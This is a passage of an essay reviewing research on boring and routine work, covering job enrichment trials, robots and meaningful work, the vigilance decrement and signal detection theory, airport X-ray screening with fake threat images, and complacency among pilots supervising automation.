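A comparison group of operators carried on as before. Over the trial, output rose by 39.6 per cent in the group with the new jobs and by 8.1 per cent in the comparison group. Absences fell by 24.1 per cent in the first group and rose by 29 per cent in the second. Scores on a job satisfaction survey were almost identical at the start, then rose by 16.5 per cent in the first group and 0.5 per cent in the second. The researchers tracked errors for only about forty experienced operators, all with the new jobs. Their error rate fell by about a third, from 1.53 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

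These are big effects, and I would expect any manager who read about them to be tempted.

However, the trial was not a clean test of the model. The researchers changed everything at once, so nobody can tell which change produced the results. Errors may have fallen simply because each operator now saw her own mistakes, and output may have risen because of the weekly printout with her name on it. The researchers did not assign operators to the two groups at random, and two of the four authors sold this kind of redesign for a living. Absences jumped in the comparison group, which suggests that something else was affecting that group and makes the contrast look larger. The survey also measured satisfaction rather than boredom, and the operators may have been pleased that somebody had finally taken an interest in them.

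Janson wrote in *Developing a Motivational Strategy* that job enrichment had aimed mainly at job satisfaction five years earlier, but that clients now wanted measurable gains in productivity and a plan for changing the whole organisation. Changes on that scale make it even harder to isolate the effect of job enrichment.

### Other employers, other results

Buchanan (1978), in *The Information Processing Component of Job Design*, cites a survey of more than 180 reported experiments that credited job design with benefits ranging from lower costs to fewer grievances. Employers had less reason to report redesigns that failed, and Buchanan also points out that properly controlled experiments are hard to run and that a few successes had received a lot of publicity.

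At least one published study describes a redesign that failed. *Effects of job redesign*, a field experiment with telephone operators, reports that the operators gained variety and autonomy but became no more motivated or involved in their work. Older operators got on less well with their colleagues afterwards, and supervisors felt less secure in their jobs.

Two other trials suggest that workers' output is a poor guide to their interest in the work. Locke, Sirota and Wolfson (1981), in *An Experimental Case Study of the Successes and Failures of Job Enrichment*, enriched the jobs in three clerical units of a government agency and matched each with a similar unit for comparison. Productivity and attendance improved in the enriched units, but attitudes did not. The researchers attributed the gains largely to more efficient procedures, feedback and competition, and thought the clerks had been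 hoping for better pay.

The other trial began with bank tellers who called their tasks boring and themselves "glorified clerks" (Grant, Fried and Juillerat, 2012). Managers gave them more kinds of transaction to handle and more freedom to make small decisions. Ricky Griffin followed the tellers for four years. Their satisfaction rose within six months but returned to its old level by the end of the second year. Their performance was unchanged at six months but had improved after two years, and it stayed better. If renewed interest had driven the improvement, satisfaction and performance should have risen and fallen together. The tellers may just have needed time to learn the new tasks before their performance improved, and their satisfaction seems to have faded as they got used to the work.

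*Integrating Motivational, Social, and Contextual Work Design Features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) combined 259 studies of about 220,000 people. Features like those in Hackman and Oldham's model accounted for 34 per cent of the differences between people in job satisfaction and 25 per cent of the differences in rated performance. Of the three experiences in the model, a sense that the work was meaningful explained more of the connection than the other two. Social features, such as support from colleagues, accounted for another 17 per cent of the differences in satisfaction. The connection between a job's design and people's attitudes to it is therefore well established. But most of these studies were surveys taken at one time, and combining them does not solve the problem that the same person described both the job and her feelings about it.

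### What other people say about the job

Salancik and Pfeffer (1978), in *A Social Information Processing Approach to Job Attitudes and Task Design*, turned that problem into an objection to the whole approach. They argued that people's attitudes to a job depend partly on the job itself, but also on what they hear colleagues like or complain about, and on what they infer from their own past behaviour. A questionnaire can also change those attitudes. A worker who has never thought about whether his job has variety may start to mind the lack of it after a psychologist asks him about it.

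This may explain the answer Münsterberg's bulb wrapper gave. When the professor asked about the job she had done for twelve years, she had good reason to decide that it must be interesting, because she had stayed. The Travelers operators knew that management was trying to improve their jobs, and knowing this may have been enough to make them like the jobs more. Streker Seeborg found a similar effect in *The Influence of Employee Participation in Job Redesign*, where the same changes seemed better to employees who had helped to design them.

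Griffin tested the objection in two factories. He changed the tasks in some groups, trained supervisors to speak favourably about the tasks in others, and did both in the rest. Each measure made workers rate their jobs as richer and more satisfying, but only the changes to the tasks raised output. The task therefore has effects of its own, but Salancik and Pfeffer were right that talk affects attitudes. The same routine may be tedious in one workshop and tolerable in another, depending on what coworkers think of it.

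### Industrial robots

In all these cases people did the routine work themselves, whether or not some planning was added to their jobs. Industrial robots take over part of that work. If routine were the only problem, the remaining workers should find their jobs more worthwhile.

Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2024), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, looked for such an effect in twenty European countries. They combined workers' answers to the European Working Conditions Survey with figures on the number of robots in each industry, and compared workers in industries that had adopted robots to different degrees. The survey asks, among other things, how often people feel they are doing useful work and how far they can choose their methods and pace.

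A simple comparison could mislead, because an industry might buy robots for reasons that also affect how workers feel, such as a staff shortage. The economists therefore also used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the part of robot adoption that can be predicted from some outside influence. It works only if that influence is connected with how workers feel only through robot adoption, which the data cannot fully prove.

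They estimate that doubling the number of robots relative to workers makes work 0.9 per cent less meaningful and lowers autonomy by 1 per cent. Relations with colleagues also suffered, but people's sense of their own competence did not. An individual probably wouldn't notice a change of 1 per cent. But this is an average over everyone in an industry, including accountants and salespeople who never go near a robot, so the effect on people who work beside one could be much larger. The survey also covers different people each time, so some of the decline might come from a change in who works in these industries rather than from a change in anyone's job.

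The loss of autonomy was concentrated among people with repetitive, monotonous tasks. People who worked with computers, or whose jobs involved a lot of contact with others, fared better. Nikolova and colleagues warn that automation can make work more repetitive if the machine takes over the skilled part of a job and leaves a person to serve it. A welder, for instance, might spend the day loading parts for a welding robot, at the robot's pace. The survey supports this only indirectly, since it compares groups of workers and does not follow individuals through the change.

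Münsterberg's machine feeder already had a job of this sort in 1913. The machine cut the holes, and the feeder pushed the strips in and watched for any that were out of place. He said he liked the work, but he controlled how fast the strips went in, could see at once when one was wrong, and was paid for every thousand holes. By Hackman and Oldham's formula, a worker who loads a robot at the robot's pace has lost that autonomy and may have lost the feedback too.

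## Radar watch-keeping and airport X-ray screening

During the Second World War, radar observers in British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay spent long flights with only a screen to look at, watching for the blip of a German submarine. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they were well trained and had obvious reasons to do the job well, but they missed more and more blips as a patrol went on. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

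Mackworth built a simplified version of the radar screen. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that travelled round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, moving the same distance every second. The only other event was an occasional skipped step, which the watcher had to report. Shalev reports twelve skips in twenty minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about twelve per half-hour. At both rates, the pointer made at least a hundred ordinary movements for every skip.

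Some people watched for two hours, and their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and many other laboratories have since found it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three of them. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85 per cent of signals at the start to about 75 per cent at the end. In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to just above 50.

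Shalev concludes that keeping up performance over long periods is beyond human capacity. That seems too strong, because people were still catching more than half of the signals at the end of these sessions. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and concluded that the loss was small and essentially complete within about 35 minutes, at least when the signal didn't move. He partly blamed tired eyes for the larger losses with moving signals. But even a small loss would matter to an air force hunting submarines, and a loss that sets in within half an hour is hard to avoid by shortening patrols.

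### What brought the watchers back

Mackworth gave some watchers a half-hour break after their first half-hour, and they recovered completely. Others had a telephone beside them and knew that instructions might come. Waiting for the call made them worse at the clock test. The call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Another group saw a second display on which an aircraft seemed to enter a danger zone. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert and expect more signals when this happened, but they did no better.

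Klein and Feltmate add that telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Short interruptions could do the same. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, performance declined much less among people who stopped for thirty seconds every five minutes than among people who watched without a pause.

The benefit of a break is weak evidence about the cause, since a break would restore a tired person and also relieve a bored one. The telephone call is better evidence because it gave nobody a rest. People who had been watching for an hour suddenly did better after it, so they had not simply lost the ability to see skips. It is less clear why the call helped. Shalev describes the message as motivating, while Klein and Feltmate treat the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The danger-zone result supports Klein and Feltmate, because those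 watchers also had a reason to try harder but did no better.

### Different ways of missing a signal

A watcher who fails to report a skip may have been unable to tell it from an ordinary step, or she may have thought she saw something and decided that it probably wasn't a skip. Early researchers mostly counted detections, which doesn't distinguish between these cases. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent explained signal detection theory, a method that can distinguish between them.

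The theory assumes that every event, signal or not, leaves the watcher with an impression of some strength. Signals leave stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so a weak signal can seem like nothing and an ordinary step can seem like a skip. The watcher reports a signal whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. The report is a hit if there was a signal and a false alarm if there wasn't.

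Her *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of impression follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the distribution.

Suppose a watcher at first reports 80 per cent of signals and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of non-signals. Because 10 per cent of non-signals pass her threshold, it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average non-signal. Because 80 per cent of signals pass it, the average signal lies a further 0.84 above the threshold. Her sensitivity is the sum of these distances, about 2.1. An hour later, she reports 60 per cent of signals and raises false alarms on 4 per cent of non-signals. Her threshold has risen to 1.75, the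 average signal is only 0.25 above it, and her sensitivity is 2.0. Her ability to tell signals from non-signals has fallen only slightly, but she now needs stronger evidence before she reports a signal.

The table compares her with two other watchers who start out the same and whose hits also fall to 60 per cent.

| | Hits | False alarms | Threshold | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 1.28 | 2.12 |
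| Later, more cautious | 60% | 4% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Later, sees less well | 60% | 10% | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Later, not looking a quarter of the time | 60% | 7.5% | 1.44 | 1.69 |

If we counted only detections, the same thing would seem to have happened to all three, which is why Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object to the usual way of measuring vigilance. The last row illustrates the possibility, raised by Jerison and Pickett in 1963, that people may just stop looking. Someone who looks away or daydreams for a quarter of the watch will report a quarter fewer signals and a quarter fewer false alarms. Her calculated sensitivity will then be lower and her calculated threshold higher, although neither changed while she was paying attention.

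An employer would need to treat these watchers differently. The cautious one needs a reason to lower her threshold for reporting, such as feedback on what she misses or more frequent signals. Sending her for a rest may do little. The one who sees less well needs shorter watches, a slower stream of events or clearer signals. The National Academies report that louder or brighter signals help, and so do longer ones, up to about four seconds. Telling this watcher to report more would raise both her hits and her false alarms. The one who looks away needs something to draw her eyes back to the display, or a display she can't avoid seeing. In one experiment, people fixed closely to a visual display detected signals as well as people usually do when listening for them.

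The cautious watcher may not need correcting. If ten out of 1,000 events are signals, she at first finds eight and raises 99 false alarms, and later finds six and raises about 40. Whether avoiding about 60 false alarms justifies missing two more signals depends on what the signals are.

She may also have been too ready to report signals at the start. Teichner points out that experimenters usually let people practise with signals that come much more often than they will during the watch. People would then start out expecting too many signals, and become more cautious about reporting them as they learned how rare they were. In 1978 Craig analysed thirty published studies and found strong support for this explanation. If he was right, much of the vigilance decrement comes from people adjusting to the true signal rate, which is closer to a sensible saving of effort than to boredom.

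### Whether watchers see less well

The first two teams to apply the theory, both in 1963, disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory found that people's thresholds rose during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that their sensitivity fell.

Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile them in 1979. He played people either 15 or 30 sounds a minute and asked them to judge every one. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but sensitivity fell only among people listening for louder tones at the faster rate. Parasuraman concluded that people lose sensitivity only when they have to compare each event with a memory and the events come quickly.

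His experiment also bears on arrangements that keep a human in the loop. The listeners had to give an answer for each sound and say how confident they were, and they still missed more signals as time went on.

In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity under the great majority of conditions, including many where Parasuraman would not have expected it. Thomson, Besner and Smilek replied in 2016 that the loss might be an illusion. People in these experiments raise very few false alarms, so if they become stricter about what they report, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall any further. The formula then gives a lower sensitivity even if their ability to detect signals has not changed.

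To test this, they showed people a stream of words and asked them to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream included occasional lures, the names of other creatures. People responded to lures by mistake often enough that a drop in false alarms could be measured. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, they found that people had become stricter but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues objected that Thomson's team had ignored a lot of earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

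More recent experiments vary the strength of the signal to help identify lapses, since a person who misses an obvious signal was probably not looking. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found that people became less sensitive, more cautious and more prone to lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied it to a large existing set of data and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was due to lapses. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a new paper by McCarley, Yamani and others whose title reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing, "but not sensitivity".

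The evidence has therefore moved towards the view that people's ability to detect signals changes little, but they grow more cautious about reporting them and more often stop looking. There may be exceptions when faint signals arrive in a fast stream, and Klein and Feltmate think it would be a mistake to rule them out.

### Too little work or too much

One explanation for why watchers stop looking is that the task is so undemanding that they respond automatically and their attention drifts, as pilots' attention can when the autopilot is flying. A report by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge describes a 1959 experiment in which Bakan gave watchers an extra job and they missed fewer signals. The National Academies mention similar results from Adams, who had people monitor between six and 36 sources at once for several hours. The participants missed many signals, but their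 performance hardly declined over time.

However, Jerison found that people watching three displays got worse almost immediately. Loeb and colleagues found that additional mental work helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned. This roughly fits Westgate and Wilson's theory of boredom, which predicts that a task can be too hard to hold attention as well as too easy. An employer who gives a watcher extra work to keep her alert could easily give her too much.

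Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews took the opposite view in 2008. They argued that watching is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources people can't replenish during the watch. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reports that people decline more in tasks that require them to hold more in memory. They also do worse when ordinary events come faster, even if each event is just as likely to be a signal. Irregular intervals between events worsen performance further, perhaps because the watcher can't rest between them. If people's only problem were having too little to do, a busier display should have helped.

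Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that people keep the same amount of attention but gradually lose control over it, so more of it drifts to thoughts unrelated to the task. This could explain why performance falls most on demanding tasks, because someone who is half daydreaming may have enough attention left for an easy task but not for a hard one. Schwartzman and colleagues have found that people's minds wander more as their performance falls, even in short sessions, but most theories of boredom would also predict this.

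Two recent studies, by Schwartzman's team and by Drody and colleagues, tried to separate these explanations by making people more motivated or more interested. Performance then fell less over time, and there was less of an increase in mind wandering and in using other media during the task. Lupiáñez and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a resource runs out. (Smilek, one of the three, is also one of the authors of the theory about control.)

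The result is hard to explain by depletion alone, since interest shouldn't restore a resource that has run out. But the resource may only have been low, and people may use what remains more freely on something they care about. We also can't tell from the result whether the less motivated people lost control of their attention or chose to use it on something else, as Kurzban's theory would suggest. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports that regular feedback reduces the decline. This finding is similarly hard to interpret, because feedback can inform people, motivate them and break up the monotony at the same time.

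Detection also declines during watching tasks in animals that seem unlikely to be bored. Melrose and colleagues gave people and jumping spiders comparable tasks lasting about twelve minutes. The people's detections fell from roughly 80 to 70 per cent, and the spiders' from 57 to 40. In a later experiment, caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Something simpler than boredom, such as a nervous system that responds less to a repeated stimulus, may also explain part of the human decline. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to act together, in proportions that depend on the task.

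### Rare weapons in X-ray images

An airport screener is in the loop because she looks at an X-ray image of each bag and either clears it or sends it for a search. Unlike a radar observer, she always has something to look at. But hardly any bags contain a weapon, and most screeners will never see a real bomb.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that rarity alone makes people miss more targets. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on pictures in which they had found nothing. This effect is different from the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long someone has been looking.

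Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect it. Let *p* be the chance that a bag contains a weapon, *F* the cost of a needless search and *M* the cost of a missed weapon. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a screener should call for a search when

*L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)*

where *L* is how many times likelier her impression of the image would be if there were a weapon than if there weren't. Say the two mistakes are equally costly. If half the bags contain weapons, she should search whenever *L* is above 1. If one bag in a hundred does, she should wait until *L* is above 99, and will miss many more weapons as a result.

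At an airport, missing a bomb is much worse than searching a bag needlessly, and a large enough *M* would offset the rarity of bombs. But a screener sees needless searches lengthen the queue and annoy passengers every day, and she will probably never see the consequences of a missed bomb. She is in a similar position to the clerk who does the tedious work of checking invoices while the firm bears the loss from any missed errors.

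Experiments support the idea that rarity changes the threshold for reporting a target. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the proportion of targets between 2 and 36 per cent, and people had both more hits and more false alarms when targets were common. Wolfe's group reported in 2007 that rarity changed people's threshold and not their sensitivity.

The same year, Fleck and Mitroff suggested instead that people who nearly always answer "no" may get into a rhythm and press the button before they have finished looking. When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then tried this with images of luggage, which are harder to search, and people still missed many of the rare targets. A chance to correct slips is therefore useful, but it wouldn't solve the problem for screeners. The same may be true for programmers who approve an AI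 agent's commands when few of them are dangerous.

### Fake threats

Airports can make weapons seem more common than they are through threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb from a library to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images have been altered. If she reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was a test and she passed. If she clears the bag, it shows her what she missed. The software also records her answers, so her employer can see how often she detects the fakes.

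Software that adds fake threats to X-ray images gives screeners much more practice at finding them. Suppose that one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon and that a screener sees 1,000 bags a day. She would see a real weapon about once every hundred working days. If the software adds a fake threat to one bag in fifty, she also sees about twenty fakes a day and learns immediately whether she caught each one.

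Laboratory studies give some reason to think that showing screeners fake threats helps them detect real ones. The National Academies cite several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals kept doing better than others after signals became rare. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, several attempts to get people to lower their threshold for reporting a target failed, but short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback worked. People then kept a lower threshold through longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback. The subjects were laboratory volunteers, though, and airports can't easily check whether fakes improve the detection of real bombs, because real bombs are so rare.

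In clock tests from the 1950s and 1960s, adding artificial signals reduced the vigilance decrement if they looked like the real ones but had no effect if they looked very different. A screener who has learned to spot the fake images in the test library may score well and still miss a bomb that looks like none of them, so her scores could overstate how well she finds real bombs.

A lower threshold also leads to more needless searches. If fake threats brought the invented watcher's threshold back down to where it started, she would find 80 per cent of weapons instead of 60, but would call for about 100 needless searches per thousand bags instead of 40. An airport that won't pay for the extra searches will press her to clear more bags, which raises her threshold again.

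Fake threats might help a screener whose mind wanders, since they give her something to find and her performance is scored. The bulb wrapper Münsterberg described kept herself going in a similar way by counting boxes. But if a screener sees less well after a long spell of fast-moving bags, fake threats will only measure the decline, and she would need a slower belt or a break.

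## Pilots in automated cockpits

An airline pilot has to notice that the automation has gone wrong and then fly the aircraft herself, perhaps after hours of not flying it, whereas an airport screener only has to notice a weapon for other people to deal with. Keeping the pilot alert would not be enough, since she could spot a fault at once and still handle it badly.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of this problem. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, but people have since applied its argument to many other kinds of automation, including AI agents.

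### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which tend to be the easy ones.
2. The operator keeps the rest, which means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. To take over, she needs skill at controlling the process, knowledge of how it behaves, and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
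4. People acquire and keep all of these by controlling the process, which she no longer does.
5. Automation therefore takes away the practice she needs for the emergencies it leaves her.

Bainbridge argues that an expert operator who only watches a process may turn back into a beginner. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far, and sends it back and forth around the target. If an expert who has lost her skill takes over and sees an odd reading, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her own last adjustment. She will also be taking over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

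Knowledge also fades when people don't use it. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never have that experience.

Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get an up-to-date picture of what it was doing. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that much time. Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of understanding a situation and taking over after a machine has been in control.

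Bainbridge also thought that people were incapable of the monitoring itself. She overstated what Mackworth's clock experiments had shown about this, but her other objections to relying on human monitors don't depend on those experiments. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. An employer can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether any particular decision is right.

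Boredom comes up here only in passing. Bainbridge calls monitoring "very boring but very responsible" when the operator can't keep up her skills, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes jobs that combine great responsibility with very little to do. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators may have been bored, but she tells the story to show how much people value their skills.

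Most of Bainbridge's argument would also apply to an operator who was never bored, because that operator would still be out of practice. An interested operator might follow the process mentally and so forget less, but Bainbridge offers no data on that.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Aviation investigators had used the word "complacency" since at least the 1970s to describe pilots wrongly assuming all was well. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) claimed the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. They ran two experiments with forty people in total. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the main design in detail.

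Twenty-four people did three jobs at once on a computer screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges every ten minutes. The software corrected most of them, and the person had ten seconds to catch each of the others. A green "OK" light stayed on when the software missed a fault, so only someone looking at the gauges would notice the fault.

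For half of these people, the software caught the same number of faults throughout, either fourteen or nine out of sixteen. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone worked through four half-hour sessions.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, people whose software varied caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth ten-minute block, while the rate for people with constant software stayed low. In the last twenty minutes the experimenters shut the automation off. The people who had used constant software improved but never caught up.

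The number of faults doesn't explain this. People with constant software had to catch either two or seven faults per block, and people with varying software had to catch an average of 4.5.

People neglected the gauges only when they had other work, so boredom doesn't explain the neglect well either. In the other experiment, participants had nothing to do except supervise the gauges, which should have been duller. Parasuraman and colleagues found that these participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was constant.

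A sensible wish to save effort may not fully explain why people neglected the gauges, although the experimenters encouraged this by telling everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. Someone weighing effort against benefit should have checked the worse software more often. It missed seven of sixteen faults and the better software missed two, yet the experiment found no difference in performance between the people supervising each. With so few people in each condition, it could easily have overlooked one. Neglecting the gauges also didn't measurably help people with their other tasks. They may not have known how bad the software was because they had stopped checking the gauges.

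Real cockpit equipment fails far less often than one time in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance when equipment was at least 99 per cent reliable, but they didn't test this.

### How automation bias differs

Complacency is a failure to check, whereas automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a pilot may fly an aircraft with a system that warns of engine fires. She is complacent if she doesn't check the engine temperature because no warning has sounded, and so misses that it is climbing. If a warning sounds and she shuts the engine down without checking the temperature, which is normal, she shows automation bias.

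Automation bias and complacency overlap. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The researchers count both errors as automation bias, although the first looks much like complacency.

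The distinction still matters for boredom. A complacent pilot may be bored, because nothing is happening and nothing prompts her to look. A pilot who has just heard a fire warning is alert. If she acts on it without checking, she is more likely to be rushing, or to trust the machine more than herself, than to be bored, so making her job more interesting would not help much.

### Taking over after a failure

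In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens after someone realises that the machine has failed. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, to help with it. They tested several divisions of control between person and program, from fully manual to fully automatic. After the program failed, people who had been working with automation took longer to make decisions, and the slower decisions were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. People who had kept more control lost less of that understanding.

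Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had shifted from actively working out answers to passively receiving them. If so, a person can watch the screen throughout and still not be ready, because she has read the answers without working through the problem.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) separated the parts of a task further. Thirty people worked with automation that could take over monitoring, thinking of options, choosing between them, or carrying out the choice. They benefited most when the machine carried out the choice, but if the automation failed, they recovered worse when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. This weakens the case for having people direct and machines execute, since directing may not keep people ready to execute.

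Researchers often recommend a middle degree of automation to keep some of the efficiency without leaving people unprepared. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cautions that few studies had tested this systematically and that their results were somewhat mixed.

### What pilots think about

When automation takes over small control tasks, pilots could use the time to plan ahead, or their minds could wander from the flight. Casner and Schooler (2014) studied which happens in *Thoughts in Flight*. Eighteen airline pilots, with an average of about 11,000 flying hours, flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747 simulator. Every two minutes an experimenter asked what they were thinking about, and they answered with a number: 1 for the task at hand, 2 for something else about the flight, such as what to do next, and 3 for anything unrelated.

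The pilots had to cross two points on the route at set altitudes, and the second at a set speed as well. They could choose how much of this to automate. An aircraft that must descend 23,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute needs 11.5 minutes. If it covers 5.5 nautical miles a minute, it has to start descending about 63 nautical miles before the point. With the higher level of automation, the flight computer calculated where to start and managed the descent. With the lower level, the pilot estimated where to start, set the altitude and speed, and started the descent. The autopilot steered in both cases.

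| When the experimenter asked | Answers | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Pilot missing the altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Pilot meeting the altitude and speed | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Hands on the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
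| Hands off | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

Pilots thought ahead more when they used more automation, as its designers had hoped, and they did not daydream more. Their minds wandered when the flight was going well, at either level of automation, and when they had nothing to press. Casner and Schooler conclude that pilots are good at telling when they can safely think about something else. That would be a sensible way to manage attention, but the pilots never said whether they were bored, and a bored pilot's mind might wander at the same moments.

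Some of these percentages are based on very few answers. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts only twice while missing a target and five times at the lower level of automation. Pilots also chose the level themselves, so those who picked the lower one may have been in a different situation or trusted the computer less. Casner and Schooler expect more mind wandering on a long real flight, because this flight was short and demanding and the pilots knew someone was evaluating them.

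The comparison also left out flying by hand, which a later experiment in the same simulator included. Sixteen pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, about 12 per cent when they moved the controls themselves while an instrument showed them which way to steer, and 7 per cent when they flew without that instrument. Flying by hand therefore reduced unrelated thoughts much more than moving from one kind of supervision to another, which made little difference.

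### Northwest Flight 188

On 21 October 2009, an Airbus A320 was flying from San Diego to Minneapolis with its autopilot on. For about an hour and seventeen minutes, its two pilots had no contact with air traffic control. They flew over Minneapolis at 37,000 feet and continued for more than 100 miles.

Both pilots told the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, that they had been discussing the airline's new crew-scheduling system. Each had a laptop open, against company policy, and the first officer, who knew the system better, was explaining it to the captain. Neither responded to controllers' calls, although both remembered hearing talk on the radio. They did not notice text messages from the airline's dispatchers, or that it was time to descend. They realised where they were only after a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. They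 then contacted the controllers, turned back and landed safely.

The Board concluded that conversation and activities unrelated to the flight had distracted the pilots from monitoring the radio, the instruments and the flight's progress. Both pilots denied sleeping or being tired, and they had had nineteen hours off in San Diego. Their word is the main evidence that they were distracted rather than asleep, because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last half-hour, and they had reason to prefer that explanation.

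The autopilot had not failed. It held its set altitude and would not start the descent until a pilot entered the command. The pilots therefore missed their own next task, unlike the people watching Parasuraman's gauges, who missed a machine's error.

By the pilots' account, they were not bored during the conversation. The new system held their attention, and it mattered to them because it would determine when they worked. The evidence directly supports the view that they were distracted, and boredom may explain why they opened the laptops. Cruising on autopilot gives two experienced pilots little to do, and Kurzban's theory predicts that they would turn to anything more rewarding. But the official findings don't establish that either man was bored beforehand, and people also discuss their schedules in the middle of interesting work.

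This case is harder to explain as a sensible saving of attention. A pilot loses little by letting her mind wander for two minutes on a quiet stretch of the route, but these pilots ignored the radio for over an hour, knowing that controllers call regularly. They may have reasonably decided to look away briefly and then lost track of time.

Flight 188 is also a warning that giving overseers something else to do may not be enough. The two pilots were talking about their rosters, which kept them alert but did not keep their attention on the aircraft. By contrast, Casner and Schooler describe an earlier study in which Casner found that even perfunctory talk between pilots about where they were and where they were going reversed the loss of awareness that came with automated navigation.

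### Handing the task back

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, mainly to keep up their skills. This might also make them better at monitoring the process.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with much the same joystick, fuel and gauge tasks. People worked for three half-hour sessions while software handled the engine gauges. In one group, everyone took the gauges back for ten minutes after forty minutes of automation. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take them back. In the comparison groups, the software kept the gauges throughout.

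All the groups were poor at catching the software's failures for the first forty minutes. The two groups that then took over the gauges manually for ten minutes caught significantly more failures afterward than before, and the benefit lasted into later periods of automation.

It is hard to say why this works. Ten minutes of a different activity could relieve boredom. But someone who handles every fault herself also learns how often faults occur and what they look like. She may then watch the software more closely because she has a better idea of what it could miss. Giving a third group ten minutes of an unrelated but interesting task would help separate these explanations, because that group should also improve if boredom were the problem.

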